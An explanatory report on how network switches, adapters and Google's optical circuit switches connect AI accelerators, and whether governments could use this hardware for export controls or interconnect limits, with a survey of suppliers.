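# Network switches, adapters and optical circuit switches as a control point for AI computing

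## What do switches and network adapters do in an AI cluster?

An AI training cluster is a collection of accelerators that work on one model at the same time. An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI training and inference (running a finished model), such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The largest clusters have hundreds of thousands of accelerators. No single chip could store a frontier model or process its training data in a reasonable time, so the accelerators divide the work and exchange intermediate results throughout. Network adapters and packet switches carry much of that exchange. A network adapter, also called a network interface card (NIC), connects a server or an accelerator to the network. A packet switch reads the address on each packet of data and forwards it to the right port. Its main integrated circuit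 is called the switch chip.

The United States and allied governments already restrict exports of accelerators. Thousands of accelerators can work as one training system only if other hardware connects them, so a government might be able to control that hardware instead of the chips, or alongside them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats fast communication between accelerators as a key requirement for training state-of-the-art systems, and counts adapters and switches among the hardware through which a regulator might act. Whether that is practical depends a good deal on what these devices do with training data and how many of them a cluster needs.

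### The path of a gradient

The simplest way to divide training is data parallelism, in which each accelerator or group of accelerators holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. In each training step, every copy computes a gradient, a list with one number per model parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's error. The gradients differ because the data differ, and if each copy applied only its own gradient, the copies would no longer match. An operation called all-reduce therefore adds the gradients together and gives every copy the same total.

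The amount of data the network carries during an all-reduce depends on how the accelerators organise the exchange, as *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows in detail. Let p be the number of accelerators and M the size of the gradient. If every accelerator sends its gradient to all the others, each one sends (p − 1) × M. Ring all-reduce reduces this by arranging the accelerators in a logical circle and cutting the gradient into p chunks. On the first lap, the chunks travel round the circle and each accelerator adds its own values to the chunks it receives, until every accelerator holds one chunk that contains the full sum. A second lap passes the finished chunks round until every accelerator has all of them. Each accelerator then sends 2(p − 1)/p × M in total, which is less than twice the size of the gradient, however large the cluster. The paper's example is a 256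 MB gradient from a small model in the style of GPT-2. With 1,000 accelerators, each would send about 256 GB of data using the first method and about 512 MB using the ring.

The ring needs 2(p − 1) consecutive rounds. A tree-shaped schedule moves the same total in about 2 log₂ p rounds, which suits small messages, but links near the root can become bottlenecks. A software library, such as NVIDIA's NCCL, selects the schedule and determines what each accelerator sends and where.

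Suppose an accelerator has to send a chunk of data to its neighbour in the ring, which sits in another rack. In ordinary networking, the operating system would copy the data through main memory and its own network software before the adapter could send it. At hundreds of gigabits per second, this becomes a bottleneck. AI clusters instead use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the sending adapter reads the data directly from memory and the receiving adapter writes it directly into memory at the other end, with little work for either server's processor. NVIDIA's GPUDirect lets the adapters read and write the accelerators' own memory.

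The adapter cuts the chunk into packets and sends them to a leaf switch, which connects a group of neighbouring adapters. If the destination adapter is plugged into the same leaf, the leaf forwards the packets directly. Otherwise, it sends them up to a spine switch, which only connects leaves to one another. The spine sends the packets to the destination's leaf, which forwards them to the receiving adapter. Where the cable is a fibre, an optical transceiver at each end converts electrical signals to light and back. The receiving accelerator adds the chunk to its own and sends the sum to the next neighbour. By the end of the second lap, the first accelerator has its gradient back with the gradients from all the other accelerators added to it.

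### Congestion and lost packets

Training of this kind is synchronous. No accelerator can start the next step until the all-reduce finishes, and the all-reduce finishes when its slowest transfer does. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the engineers of NVIDIA's Ethernet system for AI, describes how traffic at a switch changes when one machine lags. That machine's traffic fluctuates, while every healthy machine alternates between sending at full speed and sending nothing.

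The traffic also comes in bursts, because all the accelerators finish a computation at about the same moment. At 800 Gb/s, a transfer of a few to tens of megabytes takes on the order of 100 microseconds, and the wait in a short queue at one switch is a sizeable fraction of that. In a simulation by Khashab and colleagues, a switch that spread packets across 256 ports using information 100 nanoseconds old kept its queues short. When the information was one microsecond old, the queues grew almost fivefold. At 2.5 microseconds the choice of port was in effect random, which added about 20 microseconds to the slowest deliveries. This is why such decisions have moved from software into the switch chip and the adapter.

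If a queue overflows, the switch drops packets and the sender has to detect the loss and resend them. *Communication-Semantic-Aware RDMA Loss Recovery for QP-scalable Hyperscale AI Training* (2026) reports that even a few lost packets can delay the whole iteration. Many AI networks therefore run Ethernet in a lossless mode, in which a switch with a filling buffer signals the upstream device to pause. Pausing prevents the loss, but it can also spread congestion backwards and hold up traffic bound for other destinations. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta, to control congestion, first tried a standard scheme that slows senders when queues build, then abandoned it and had the collective library regulate the traffic.

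The benefit of a better network is harder to establish, since most of the measurements come from sellers. Khashab and colleagues compared their system, Spectrum-X, with conventional Ethernet on 400 Gb/s ports. Conventional Ethernet assigns each flow to a fixed path, and flows assigned to the same path collided. The median pair of GPUs got 300 Gb/s and some pairs got 25, while nearly every pair on Spectrum-X got 377 or more. Training a DeepSeek-V3 model on 16 servers took 667 milliseconds per step on Spectrum-X and about a tenth longer, 735 milliseconds, on conventional Ethernet. When other jobs loaded the same network, the step time hardly changed on Spectrum-X but rose to 1.18 seconds on conventional Ethernet. Sixteen servers is a very small cluster, and the penalty probably grows with size. Still, the conventional network did train the model. A buyer left with worse networking loses time,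 and how much time is central to any policy of denial.

### Scale-up and scale-out networks

A cluster contains at least two networks. The scale-up network uses very fast links to join accelerators within a server, a rack or a pod (a group of accelerators that works as one unit). The much slower scale-out network joins those servers, racks or pods into a cluster, using the leaf and spine switches and the adapters described above. A cluster usually also has a separate front-end network for loading data, saving the model and connecting to users, which carries traffic much like that of any other data centre.

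Clusters have separate scale-up and scale-out networks because some ways of dividing a model need far more communication than data parallelism does. Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic of every layer among several accelerators, which then have to combine their partial results several times per layer. In the worked example by Avesani and colleagues, eight GPUs share a small model and perform a 50 MB all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds in the forward pass through the layers and every 3 milliseconds in the backward pass. By the ring formula, the forward pass alone requires about 59 GB/s from each GPU, more than the 50 GB/s a 400 Gb/s network port can carry. Data parallelism needs only one all-reduce per update, and pipeline parallelism, which puts successive layers on different accelerators, passes results only at the boundaries between accelerators. Designers therefore keep tensor parallelism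 inside the scale-up network and let data and pipeline parallelism use the scale-out network.

The scale-up network in NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is NVLink. According to NVIDIA, it gives each of the 72 GPUs 3.6 terabytes per second, counting both directions. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post, lists 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU between racks. In one direction, each GPU therefore has 1.8 TB/s within the rack and 0.2 TB/s between racks, a ratio of nine to one. The NVLink switches also do some of the addition in an all-reduce, which reduces both the GPUs' work and their traffic.

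Export rules have already limited scale-up networking once. The H800, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, is a version of NVIDIA's H100 with NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with those rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the company gave up tensor parallelism during training and fitted each eight-GPU server with eight 400 Gb/s adapters to make up for some of the lost bandwidth. This moved traffic onto the scale-out network, which was less tightly restricted.

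The boundary between scale-up and scale-out networks is not fixed either. NVIDIA plans NVLink domains of up to 1,152 GPUs. Broadcom (2026), announcing volume production of its latest switch chip, the Tomahawk 6, quotes an analyst who says a single chip could connect 512 accelerators in a scale-up network. The same chip also serves in scale-out networks. Google's TPU pods instead use optical circuit switches, which steer light from fibre to fibre without reading the data.

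### InfiniBand and Ethernet

The two main kinds of scale-out network are InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand is a dedicated high-performance network with its own adapters, links and switches, and it supports RDMA natively. Ethernet is the general standard in data centres and offices, and it supports RDMA through an added protocol called RDMA over Converged Ethernet (RoCE). The version now in general use, RoCE v2, wraps RDMA messages in ordinary internet packets, so any Ethernet network can route them. Operators can also capture and inspect those packets with standard tools, whereas NVLink traffic is hard to observe without special hardware.

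DeepSeek's engineers found that InfiniBand consistently delivered messages faster than Ethernet but was considerably more expensive. InfiniBand switches of that generation also had only 64 ports, while Ethernet switches commonly had 128. The market has since moved towards Ethernet, which made up about two-thirds of switch sales in AI clusters in early 2026, according to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro reported in TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Face a Networking Bottleneck as GPU Clusters Grow* (2026). Ethernet appeals to buyers partly because they can mix suppliers. Meta (2026) has even designed a new RDMA protocol for AI on commodity Ethernet, MetaRoCE, and is releasing the specification, reference software and a test suite through an industry body, the Open Compute Project, for anyone to build on. A control on switches and adapters would not restrict the specification or software.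 NVIDIA still offers its Vera Rubin rack with either InfiniBand or Ethernet.

The main products in each class as of late 2026 are these:

| Class | Product | Ports and speed |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch chip | Broadcom Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 Tb/s in total, for example 128 ports at 800 Gb/s or 64 at 1.6 Tb/s |
| Ethernet switch | NVIDIA Spectrum-6 | 102.4 Tb/s in total |
| InfiniBand switch | NVIDIA Quantum-X800 | 144 ports at 800 Gb/s |
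| Scale-up switch | NVIDIA NVLink 6 Switch | 3.6 TB/s per GPU, both directions together |
| Network adapter | NVIDIA ConnectX-9 | 800 Gb/s, two adapters per GPU |

Some adapters have their own processors and can inspect, encrypt or limit traffic independently of the server they sit in. The industry calls them data processing units, or DPUs. NVIDIA's current model is the BlueField-4.

### How radix sets the size of a cluster

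A switch's radix, written k below, is the number of ports it offers at a given speed. The ports share the switch chip's fixed total capacity, so a 51.2 Tb/s chip can serve 128 ports at 400 Gb/s or 256 at 200 Gb/s. Radix largely determines how many accelerators a network with a given number of switch layers can connect.

In a non-blocking network of leaf and spine switches, every endpoint (here, one adapter port) can send at full speed at the same time. If each switch has k ports, each leaf must use k/2 for endpoints and k/2 for spines, so that it has as much capacity going up as coming down. Each spine can reach k leaves, so the network can have at most k leaves with k/2 endpoints each, or k²/2 endpoints. The leaves then have k²/2 uplinks in total, which requires k/2 spines. That makes 3k/2 switches in all, or 3/k per endpoint.

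To connect more endpoints, the builder adds a third tier. Each block combines k/2 leaf switches with k/2 middle switches, and has k²/4 endpoints and k²/4 uplinks. A core switch with k ports can connect to k blocks, so k²/4 core switches use all the uplinks. The full network connects k³/4 endpoints with 5k²/4 switches (k in each of the k blocks, plus k²/4 in the core), or 5/k switches per endpoint.

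A 51.2 Tb/s chip provides 128 ports at 400 Gb/s each, so k is 128. Two tiers can then connect 128²/2 = 8,192 endpoints using 192 switches (128 leaf and 64 spine). Published figures match the formulas. For 64-port switches, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* gives 2,048 endpoints on 96 switches in two tiers and 65,536 endpoints on 5,120 switches in three. NVIDIA's manual for the 144-port Quantum-X800 gives a two-tier limit of 10,368 adapters, which is 144²/2.

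| Radix and tiers | Endpoints | Switches | Endpoints per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, two tiers | 2,048 | 96 | 21 |
| 64, three tiers | 65,536 | 5,120 | 13 |
| 128, two tiers | 8,192 | 192 | 43 |
| 128, three tiers | 524,288 | 20,480 | 26 |
| 144, two tiers | 10,368 | 216 | 48 |

Each further tier adds another 2/k. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) calculates that a data centre of 800,000 GPUs, each with an 800 Gb/s adapter, would need four tiers and 87,500 switches, about one for every nine GPUs. Its cost estimate is well above a normal networking budget.

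Builders now avoid the extra tiers by splitting the network into planes. An 800 Gb/s adapter divides its bandwidth into four ports of 200 Gb/s, and each port connects to a separate network. A 102.4 Tb/s chip has 512 ports at that speed, so each plane reaches 512²/2 = 131,072 endpoints in two tiers. Four planes take 3,072 switches, where a three-tier network of the same chips at 800 Gb/s would take 5,120. NVIDIA advertises a 1.7-fold saving in switches from its multiplane designs, which is the same 5-to-3 ratio. *Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, Lei and Dong, 2026) gives the same counts of 5,120 and 3,072 for a network of 65,536 adapters at 1.6 Tb/s in eight planes. At the prices it assumes, the cost per adapter falls by half.

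A network with multiple planes needs a more capable adapter, which must spread packets evenly across all the planes and handle packets that arrive out of order. DeepSeek's engineers wanted this design but could only partly build it, because their ConnectX-7 adapters did not support it. The next generation of adapters did. A good adapter can therefore reduce the need for additional switches to some extent.

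The formulas assume full bandwidth between all endpoints, but a buyer who is short of switches can accept less. If each leaf gives two-thirds of its ports to endpoints and one-third to spines, the number of switches per endpoint falls from 3/k to 2/k, but the network can slow down when all endpoints send across it at once. *Automated Design of Torus Networks* (2013) priced such networks and found them cheaper, though by less than half. Attaching fewer ports to the network saves more. The cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) joined 10,000 NVIDIA A100 GPUs with 122 switches of 40 ports each by connecting whole eight-GPU servers, rather than individual GPUs, and by dividing the network into two halves with a limited number of links between them.

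### Few switches, many adapters

Scale-out switches are thus far fewer than accelerators, which gives a regulator a much shorter list of devices to track. The 8,192-endpoint example has one switch for every 43 accelerators, if each accelerator has one port. As accelerators get more bandwidth, each switch serves fewer of them. A cost comparison in AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) uses 1,000 leaf and 500 spine switches for 32,000 GPUs at 1.6 Tb/s each, or one switch for every 21 GPUs, at roughly $66,000 to $80,000 per switch. Adapters and scale-up switches don't shorten the list nearly as much. DeepSeek's cluster had one scale-out adapter per GPU, Vera Rubin has two, and AMD's upcoming rack allows for three. NVIDIA's tray and rack figures imply nine trays of four NVLink switch chips per rack, or one chip for every two GPUs, and these chips sit in the same rack as the GPUs they serve.

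A government could use this hardware in two ways. The first is supply denial, which means refusing to sell or license the hardware to a buyer, who must then do without, smuggle it in or find a substitute. This happens at the border and requires no special features in the device. The second is an interconnect limit, a cap on the data that passes between groups of accelerators, set low enough to block a large training run without affecting inference. Because the cap applies to equipment the buyer already owns, the device must be able to enforce it and resist tampering. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions of this limit. One is a "fixed set" of chips with fast links to each other and severely limited links to anything outside. The other is an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or their total bandwidth, which an authority could raise or lower for a particular owner.

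A cluster needs far fewer switches than accelerators, and 192 switches are enough for a non-blocking network of 8,192 accelerators. When the goal is to deny supply, this small number leaves exporters with fewer sales to check, but it also leaves smugglers with fewer units to move. Adapters are harder to smuggle in sufficient numbers because a buyer needs thousands of them, but controlling them takes nearly as much work as controlling the accelerators themselves.

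The effect of an interconnect limit depends on how tight the cap is. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient value, with each copy spread over 64 accelerators, the ring formula gives about 50 gigabits sent by each accelerator per all-reduce. That takes a sixteenth of a second at 800 Gb/s and 50 seconds at 1 Gb/s. For comparison, a full training step of DeepSeek-V3 on about 2,000 GPUs took 20 seconds. A cap of around 1 Gb/s would cripple ordinary data-parallel training between pods, but it would do much less harm to training methods whose copies exchange updates only rarely. It is also unclear whether switches, adapters or some other device should apply the cap. O'Gara and colleagues point out that switches and adapters each receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, so neither can determine the size of the cluster on its own.

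## How do Google's optical circuit switches work, and what could be controlled through them?

An optical circuit switch (OCS) uses mirrors to redirect light without converting it into electricity. It therefore cannot read addresses or count bytes, and it receives even less information about a cluster than a packet switch does. However, it determines which groups of accelerators have a direct physical link to each other. Google has used these switches to connect its TPU pods since 2020, and a regulator could in principle check which groups are linked without reading the data.

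### How the mirrors work

*Mission Apollo* (Urata, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes Palomar, the switch that Google designed for its own data centres. Light arrives through a fibre, and a lens forms it into a narrow beam. The beam bounces off a tiny gold-coated mirror on one silicon chip, then off a mirror on a second chip, and leaves through the chosen output fibre. Each mirror tilts about two axes, so the pair can aim the beam at the right fibre and line it up with the opening. A voltage holds each mirror in position, and software corrects the tilt using a camera image of a separate infrared beam. Each chip has 176 mirrors, of which Google uses the best 136, so Palomar can connect any of 136 inputs to any of 136 outputs, always one to one.

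The mirrors take milliseconds to move. A 400 Gb/s link carries 50 megabytes in one millisecond, far more than a packet, so an OCS cannot choose a route for each packet as a packet switch does. Instead, software sets each path, which stays in place for as long as a job runs. TPU pods still route packets, but they do so on the accelerators. Each TPU has a small built-in switch that passes data to its neighbours.

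The switch saves power and time by not processing packets. The whole device draws at most 108 watts, which Urata and colleagues say is a fraction of what a packet switch of the same capacity needs. It adds almost no delay beyond the time light takes to cross it, while a packet switch adds tens or hundreds of nanoseconds.

An OCS also works at any data rate the fibre can carry. Google's optical layer has supported four generations of links, from 40 to 400 Gb/s, and the company treats the switches like a building's power and cooling equipment, which lasts for decades. A buyer's existing stock would therefore stay useful long after an export control took effect, whereas packet switches lose much of their value when the next generation of links arrives.

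### The TPU v4 pod

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a pod of 4,096 chips, made up of 64 cubes. Each cube has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 chips and fills one rack. The chips form a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which every row wraps round so that its last chip connects to its first. Fixed electrical cables join the chips inside a cube, and every link between cubes runs through the optical switches.

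Each face of a cube has 4 × 4 = 16 outgoing links, so the six faces have 96. The link at one corner of the right-hand face, for example, has to reach the same corner of a left-hand face, which belongs either to the neighbouring cube or, if the cube is used alone, to the cube itself. A switch can make either connection only if it has both the left-hand and right-hand links for that corner from every cube. A cube's 96 links therefore form 48 pairs, and each pair goes to a different switch, so 48 switches are needed. Each switch receives two links from each of the 64 cubes, so it needs 128 ports. Palomar's other eight ports are spares for testing and repairs.

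*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) explains how software uses this wiring. When a user requests a slice (a part of the pod reserved for one job) of 8 × 8 × 8 chips, the scheduler picks any eight free cubes, wherever they are in the pod. A program called the Pod Manager then assigns each cube a position and configures each of the 48 switches to make eight connections, 384 in total. *Gemini*, Google's report on its first Gemini models, reports that regrouping cubes takes around ten seconds, much longer than the mirrors take to move.

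One optical switch thus serves 85 accelerators, about twice as many as a packet switch serves in the 8,192-endpoint network described earlier. Jouppi and colleagues calculated that with InfiniBand, the pod would need 568 40-port switches, plus the adapters, even if the TPUs were already joined in groups of eight.

The number of optical switches also depends on the transceivers. Google's transceivers send light in both directions along a single fibre. *Lightwave Fabrics* (Liu, Urata and colleagues, 2023) calculates that the pod would need 96 switches with standard transceivers and 24 with a newer type that uses eight wavelengths. A regulator therefore could not infer the size of a pod from the number of switches alone.

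Jouppi and colleagues estimate that the whole optical system, including fibres and transceivers, accounts for under 5% of the pod's capital cost and under 3% of its power. Liu and colleagues compared three ways of connecting the same 4,096 chips. A pod with optical switches cost 6% more than one with fixed optical cables and used 1% more power. A pod on Google's packet-switched network cost 24% more than the one with fixed cables and used 10% more power. These are Google's internal estimates, and the company keeps the underlying prices secret.

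### The 2026 TPUs

Google kept the torus through its seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood. It split the eighth generation into two chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i mainly for running models (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

A TPU 8t pod connects 9,600 chips in a torus. ServeTheHome, covering Google's talk at Hot Chips 2026, reported that the optical switches can form slices of any size or shape within it. When a chip fails, the switches connect a spare, and the job resumes from its last saved checkpoint. If the TPU 8t still uses 64-chip cubes and the same wiring, it has 150 cubes, and each switch needs 300 ports. Liu and colleagues mentioned in 2023 that Google was developing a 300-port switch, so the new pod probably works this way.

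The TPU 8i no longer connects its chips in a torus. In a torus of 8 × 8 × 16 chips, data may have to travel halfway round each ring, which takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. This is slow for models in which any chip may need to reach any other. Google instead joins 32 chips into a group with copper cables and uses optical switches to link 36 groups directly, which reduces the longest route to seven hops. The presence of optical switches therefore no longer indicates that a pod is for training.

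| TPU | Chips in a pod | Layout | Role of the optical switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 256 | 16 × 16 torus | None |
| v3 | 1,024 | 32 × 32 torus | None |
| v4 | 4,096 | 3D torus | Join cubes of 64 chips into slices |
| 8t | 9,600 | 3D torus | Form slices and bring in spares |
| 8i | 1,152, of which up to 1,024 active | 36 linked groups | Link the groups |

Larger clusters also depend on packet switches. Google's new scale-out network, Virgo, connects more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, or about 14 full pods, through two layers of packet switches.

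### What a pod would lose without them

A torus can work without any switches, as it did in the TPU v2 and v3. Google joined four TPU v3 pods into a fixed 128 × 32 mesh, which had as many chips as a TPU v4 pod, although routing between the joined pods was limited. Small jobs that use less than one cube don't need optical switches either, and they made up 29% of TPU v4 slices on a sample day in November 2022.

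The main loss would be in reliability. A training job stops if any of its chips stops working, and in a fixed torus it needs a block of neighbouring chips that all work. With optical switches, a failed server takes out only its own cube, and any spare cube can replace it. Zu and colleagues plotted the share of time in which a job could run on Google's own pods. It fell steeply on the TPU v3 as jobs approached 1,024 chips, but stayed high on the TPU v4 up to about 3,200.

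Liu and colleagues estimated that, with servers that work 99.9% of the time, a fixed pod could offer only 25% of its capacity to jobs of 1,024 chips, compared with 75% for a pod with optical switches. Much of this gap comes from their choice to count only capacity that is available 97% of the time. A job of that size needs a block of 256 servers, and if servers fail independently, all 256 are working 77% of the time (0.999²⁵⁶). The pod has four such blocks, so on average about three are usable. But at least two are working only 96.2% of the time, just short of the 97% target, so the calculation counts only one block for the fixed pod. A 96% target would double the fixed pod's figure to 50%.

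The advantage of optical switches is much clearer when servers are less reliable. At 99% availability, a given block of 256 servers is fully working less than 8% of the time, so a pod with fixed wiring could hardly run jobs that need all 256. A pod with optical switches could still offer half its capacity. A buyer with poor hardware would therefore lose more than Google would without these switches.

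Without the switches, scheduling and construction would also be harder. On the TPU v3, a 256-chip job had to wait for 256 idle chips next to each other, and nobody could use a new pod until all 1,024 chips and their cables were in place. On the TPU v4, the same job can use any four free cubes, and Google can start using each rack when it arrives. Google keeps more than 98% of its TPU v4 chips in use, a higher share than in earlier generations, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no controlled experiment showing how much of this is due to the switches.

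Layout can greatly affect training speed, though not for every model. Liu and colleagues compared the best layout for three language models with a fixed torus of 16 × 16 × 16. A model with 70 billion parameters trained 3.32 times as fast in a long, thin torus of 4 × 4 × 256, and one with 35 billion trained 1.54 times as fast in an intermediate shape. The model with 150 billion parameters gained nothing, because the fixed shape was already the best. An operator that knew in advance which model it wanted to train could also have laid the cables in the best shape from the start.

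Packet switches could also substitute for optical switches. In simulations by Jouppi and colleagues, an all-reduce took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long over InfiniBand as over the TPU v4's own network. Because communication takes up only part of the training time, they estimated that the overall slowdown might be as little as 10%. However, the simulator left out some processing on the servers that could add to the delay. Denying a buyer optical switches would thus raise costs and waste some computing time, but it would not prevent training on a pod of this size.

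### Physical separation as a control

Optical switches look more promising for limiting the use of an existing pod. No mirror connects two slices that share a pod, and Jouppi and colleagues describe this separation as an air gap that protects customers from one another. A regulator could use the same gap to create the "fixed set" of chips that O'Gara and colleagues propose.

An inspector could easily check this boundary. Each of the 48 switches makes at most 64 connections, so a list of at most 3,072 port pairs describes every optical link in a pod of 4,096 chips. The inspector could compare that list with the approved layout, or send a test signal into one port and see where it comes out. Neither check would reveal anything about the model. For a more permanent separation, the regulator could require the operator to unplug the fibres between two groups of cubes.

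The mirrors move so often that a list of connections made in the morning would be useless by the afternoon. Zu and colleagues report many tens of thousands of connection changes per pod per day, all controlled by Google's software. Locking the mirrors would keep the list accurate, but it would stop the operator from replacing failed cubes, which is the main reason to have the switches. A secure log of every change would be less disruptive. Each switch already has a processor running Linux and reports its state to Google's monitoring system, but an outsider would have to trust the operator's records unless the hardware protected them from tampering.

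Even a perfect log would cover only one of the two networks, because chips in separate slices can still exchange data over the data centre's packet network. Google trained Gemini Ultra across pods in several data centres in this way. Liu and colleagues put the bandwidth inside a TPU v4 pod at 50 to 100 times that of the packet network. Compared with the previous generation, the TPU 8t has twice the bandwidth inside the pod but up to four times the bandwidth outside it, so separating chips optically is becoming a weaker restriction. A government that limited the size of slices would have to limit the packet network too.

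An OCS could not apply a bandwidth cap itself, because a connection is either open or closed. It could reduce the bandwidth between two cubes by closing some of the 16 links between them, but even one link carries 400 Gb/s in each direction, hundreds of times the cap of about 1 Gb/s considered earlier.

Closing a few links also slows communication between chips only slightly. Zu and colleagues measured how fast every chip could exchange data with every other when one of the 48 switches was out of service. Throughput fell by about 8% in a single cube and by about 1% in a slice of four cubes with a modified torus, where the software could route around the gap. Throughput rose slightly in a two-cube slice.

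### Who makes the switches

Google first bought optical switches from an outside supplier but had trouble with their quality and reliability at scale, so it designed its own, called Palomar. Manufacturers had built tens of thousands of Palomar switches by 2022. Only a minority can have gone into TPU v4 pods, since Google had dozens of pods in 2023 and even a hundred would need just 4,800 switches. Google also uses Palomar switches in its general data-centre networks, where they replace the spine layer and reduce capital cost by 30%. A rule covering all optical switches would therefore affect much equipment that has nothing to do with AI.

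Google's papers mention the foundry that makes the mirror chips but do not name it. A Chinese commentary (小鑫, 2025, *赛微电子*) says the main supplier is Silex Microsystems of Sweden, which received volume orders in late 2023. This is weak evidence because the publication is aimed at shareholders. If the date is right, Google probably had another source of mirror chips for the earlier switches.

Silex was under Chinese control for ten years. Semiconductor Digest reported in 2015 that GAE, a Hong Kong holding company, had bought 98% of the shares and planned to build a production line near Beijing that copied the Swedish equipment and processes. GAE is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Sai Microelectronics. Evertiq's *Silex Microsystems returns to Swedish ownership* (2025) reports that a group of Swedish investors agreed to take control in June 2025. They paid SEK 2.375 billion for 45.24% of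 the shares, according to TrendForce's *CellWise Sold the Controlling Stake in its Overseas Foundry at SEK 2.37B* (2025). When Silex later listed in Stockholm, Sai offered up to 12.2 million more shares for sale, according to Silex Microsystems' *Silex publishes prospectus and announces price for its initial public offering*, but remained a shareholder.

The sale gives Sweden more influence over the mirror supply, but Sai keeps what it learned as owner. According to the Chinese commentary, Sai is now betting on wafer production in China. It is less clear whether its factories there can make mirror arrays of Palomar's size and quality. Silex has agreed to buy a factory in Pennsylvania for $40 million (Evertiq, *Silex acquires Onsemi fab in Pennsylvania for $40 million*, 2026). The deal needs approval from CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment, and should close around the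 end of 2027.

Lumentum and Coherent, two American makers of optical components, sell alternatives to Google's optical circuit switches. Such switches can also work without mirrors. Urata and colleagues list one with 384 ports that steers light with piezoelectric actuators and one with 1,008 ports in which a robot moves the fibres. The robot takes minutes per connection, but this would hardly matter for a training run of several weeks, because a TPU v4 job keeps the same layout from start to finish. A technician could also move the fibres by hand. An export rule that named only mirror-based switches would therefore be easy to get around.

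Several start-ups are trying to put the whole switch on a chip that guides light through silicon. One is Salience Labs (Morgan, 2026, *Salience Labs Wants To Scale Up AI With Silicon Photonics Optical Switch*), and Voyant Photonics, which makes laser sensors, announced similar plans in October 2026. These switches still have few ports. PsiQuantum's prototype loses less light than its rivals but has only eight ports (Downing, 2026, *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*), while each switch in a TPU v4 pod needs 128.

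## Who makes this hardware, and how concentrated is its supply?

Google designs its own optical switches, but most operators of AI clusters buy their networking hardware from a small group of companies. These companies sell at different levels of the supply chain, so market share at one level can't be used as a measure of market share at another. Broadcom sells switch chips to firms that build switches around them, Arista sells finished switches, and NVIDIA sells adapters, switches and whole racks.

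| Layer | Main suppliers outside China | How buyers usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet switch chips | Broadcom, NVIDIA, Cisco, Marvell | Broadcom and Marvell sell the chips; NVIDIA and Cisco mostly put theirs in their own switches |
| Finished Ethernet switches | Celestica, NVIDIA, Arista, Cisco, Accton | As separate equipment |
| InfiniBand switches | NVIDIA | As separate equipment, often alongside NVIDIA's GPUs |
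| Scale-up switches | NVIDIA, with Broadcom entering | Inside a rack |
| Adapters and DPUs | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD, Intel; Amazon and Microsoft for their own use | Inside a server |

### Finished Ethernet switches

The best public figures are for finished switches. *NVIDIA Becomes #1 in Datacenter Ethernet Switching* (2026), by the market-research firm IDC, puts sales of Ethernet switches to data centres at $10.0 billion in the first quarter of 2026, of which NVIDIA had 21.5% and Arista 20.7%. The total includes switches that never carry AI traffic. Cisco had more Ethernet switch revenue overall than either company, at $4.5 billion, but 60.5% of it came from offices and campuses. The remaining $1.8 billion gives Cisco roughly 18% of the data-centre segment.

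Many of the other switches come from original design manufacturers (ODMs), which build switches to order for large customers and sell to them directly. Butler and Jirovsky (2025), also at IDC, put these direct sales at 30.2% of data-centre revenue in the third quarter of 2025. Buyers of these "white-box" switches usually choose the operating software themselves. IEEE ComSoc (2026) describes ODMs as the top choice of the largest cloud companies.

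Dell'Oro Group publishes a narrower count that covers only AI back-end networks, which connect accelerators. For the second quarter of 2026, it ranked the Canadian manufacturer Celestica first in Ethernet switch sales, closely followed by NVIDIA, then Arista and Cisco. Celestica and NVIDIA together had nearly half of such sales in 2025, according to Dell'Oro's *Ethernet More Than Doubles Size of InfiniBand as the Leading Fabric* (2026). Celestica is missing from IDC's list of leading vendors, probably because IDC counts sales by original design manufacturers (ODMs) separately.

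Rankings by revenue can also lag behind shipments. Arista defers much of its AI revenue, recording the sale some time after it delivers the switches. Dell'Oro Group noted that Arista would have come very close to Celestica and NVIDIA in the first quarter of 2026 if the deferred amount had been included. Chip orders would give a regulator earlier warning, because the switch builder places them before the customer accepts the finished equipment (Sean, *AI Cluster Networking, Explained*, 2026).

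On its earnings call for the quarter to April 2026, NVIDIA described Spectrum-X as "larger than all Ethernet network peers combined". Neither research firm's figures support this claim for switches. NVIDIA may be counting the DPUs and cables that it sells as part of Spectrum-X, or comparing itself with a narrower set of rivals. IDC said in its June 2026 release that NVIDIA led the data-centre segment for the first time, but IDC (2025) had already put it first in the second quarter of 2025, with 25.9%. NVIDIA's lead is therefore not large, and it is not growing steadily.

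### The chips inside the switches

Broadcom hardly appears in these rankings because it sells chips, and other companies record the revenue from the finished switches. Celestica, Arista and Accton build their switches mainly around Broadcom's chips. NVIDIA uses its own chips, and Cisco mostly does too.

IDC's figures allow a rough estimate of Broadcom's share. Without NVIDIA and Cisco, about 60% of data-centre switch revenue remains. Huawei also designs its own chips, and its Ethernet switch sales of $895 million would be 9% of the segment even if they all went to data centres. That leaves 52% to 61% of revenue for companies that mostly buy their chips. Marvell supplies some of these companies and Broadcom most, so Broadcom's chips are probably in about half of all data-centre Ethernet switches by value. Its share of chip sales could differ, because the price of a switch also covers its chassis,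 software and support, which vary from seller to seller.

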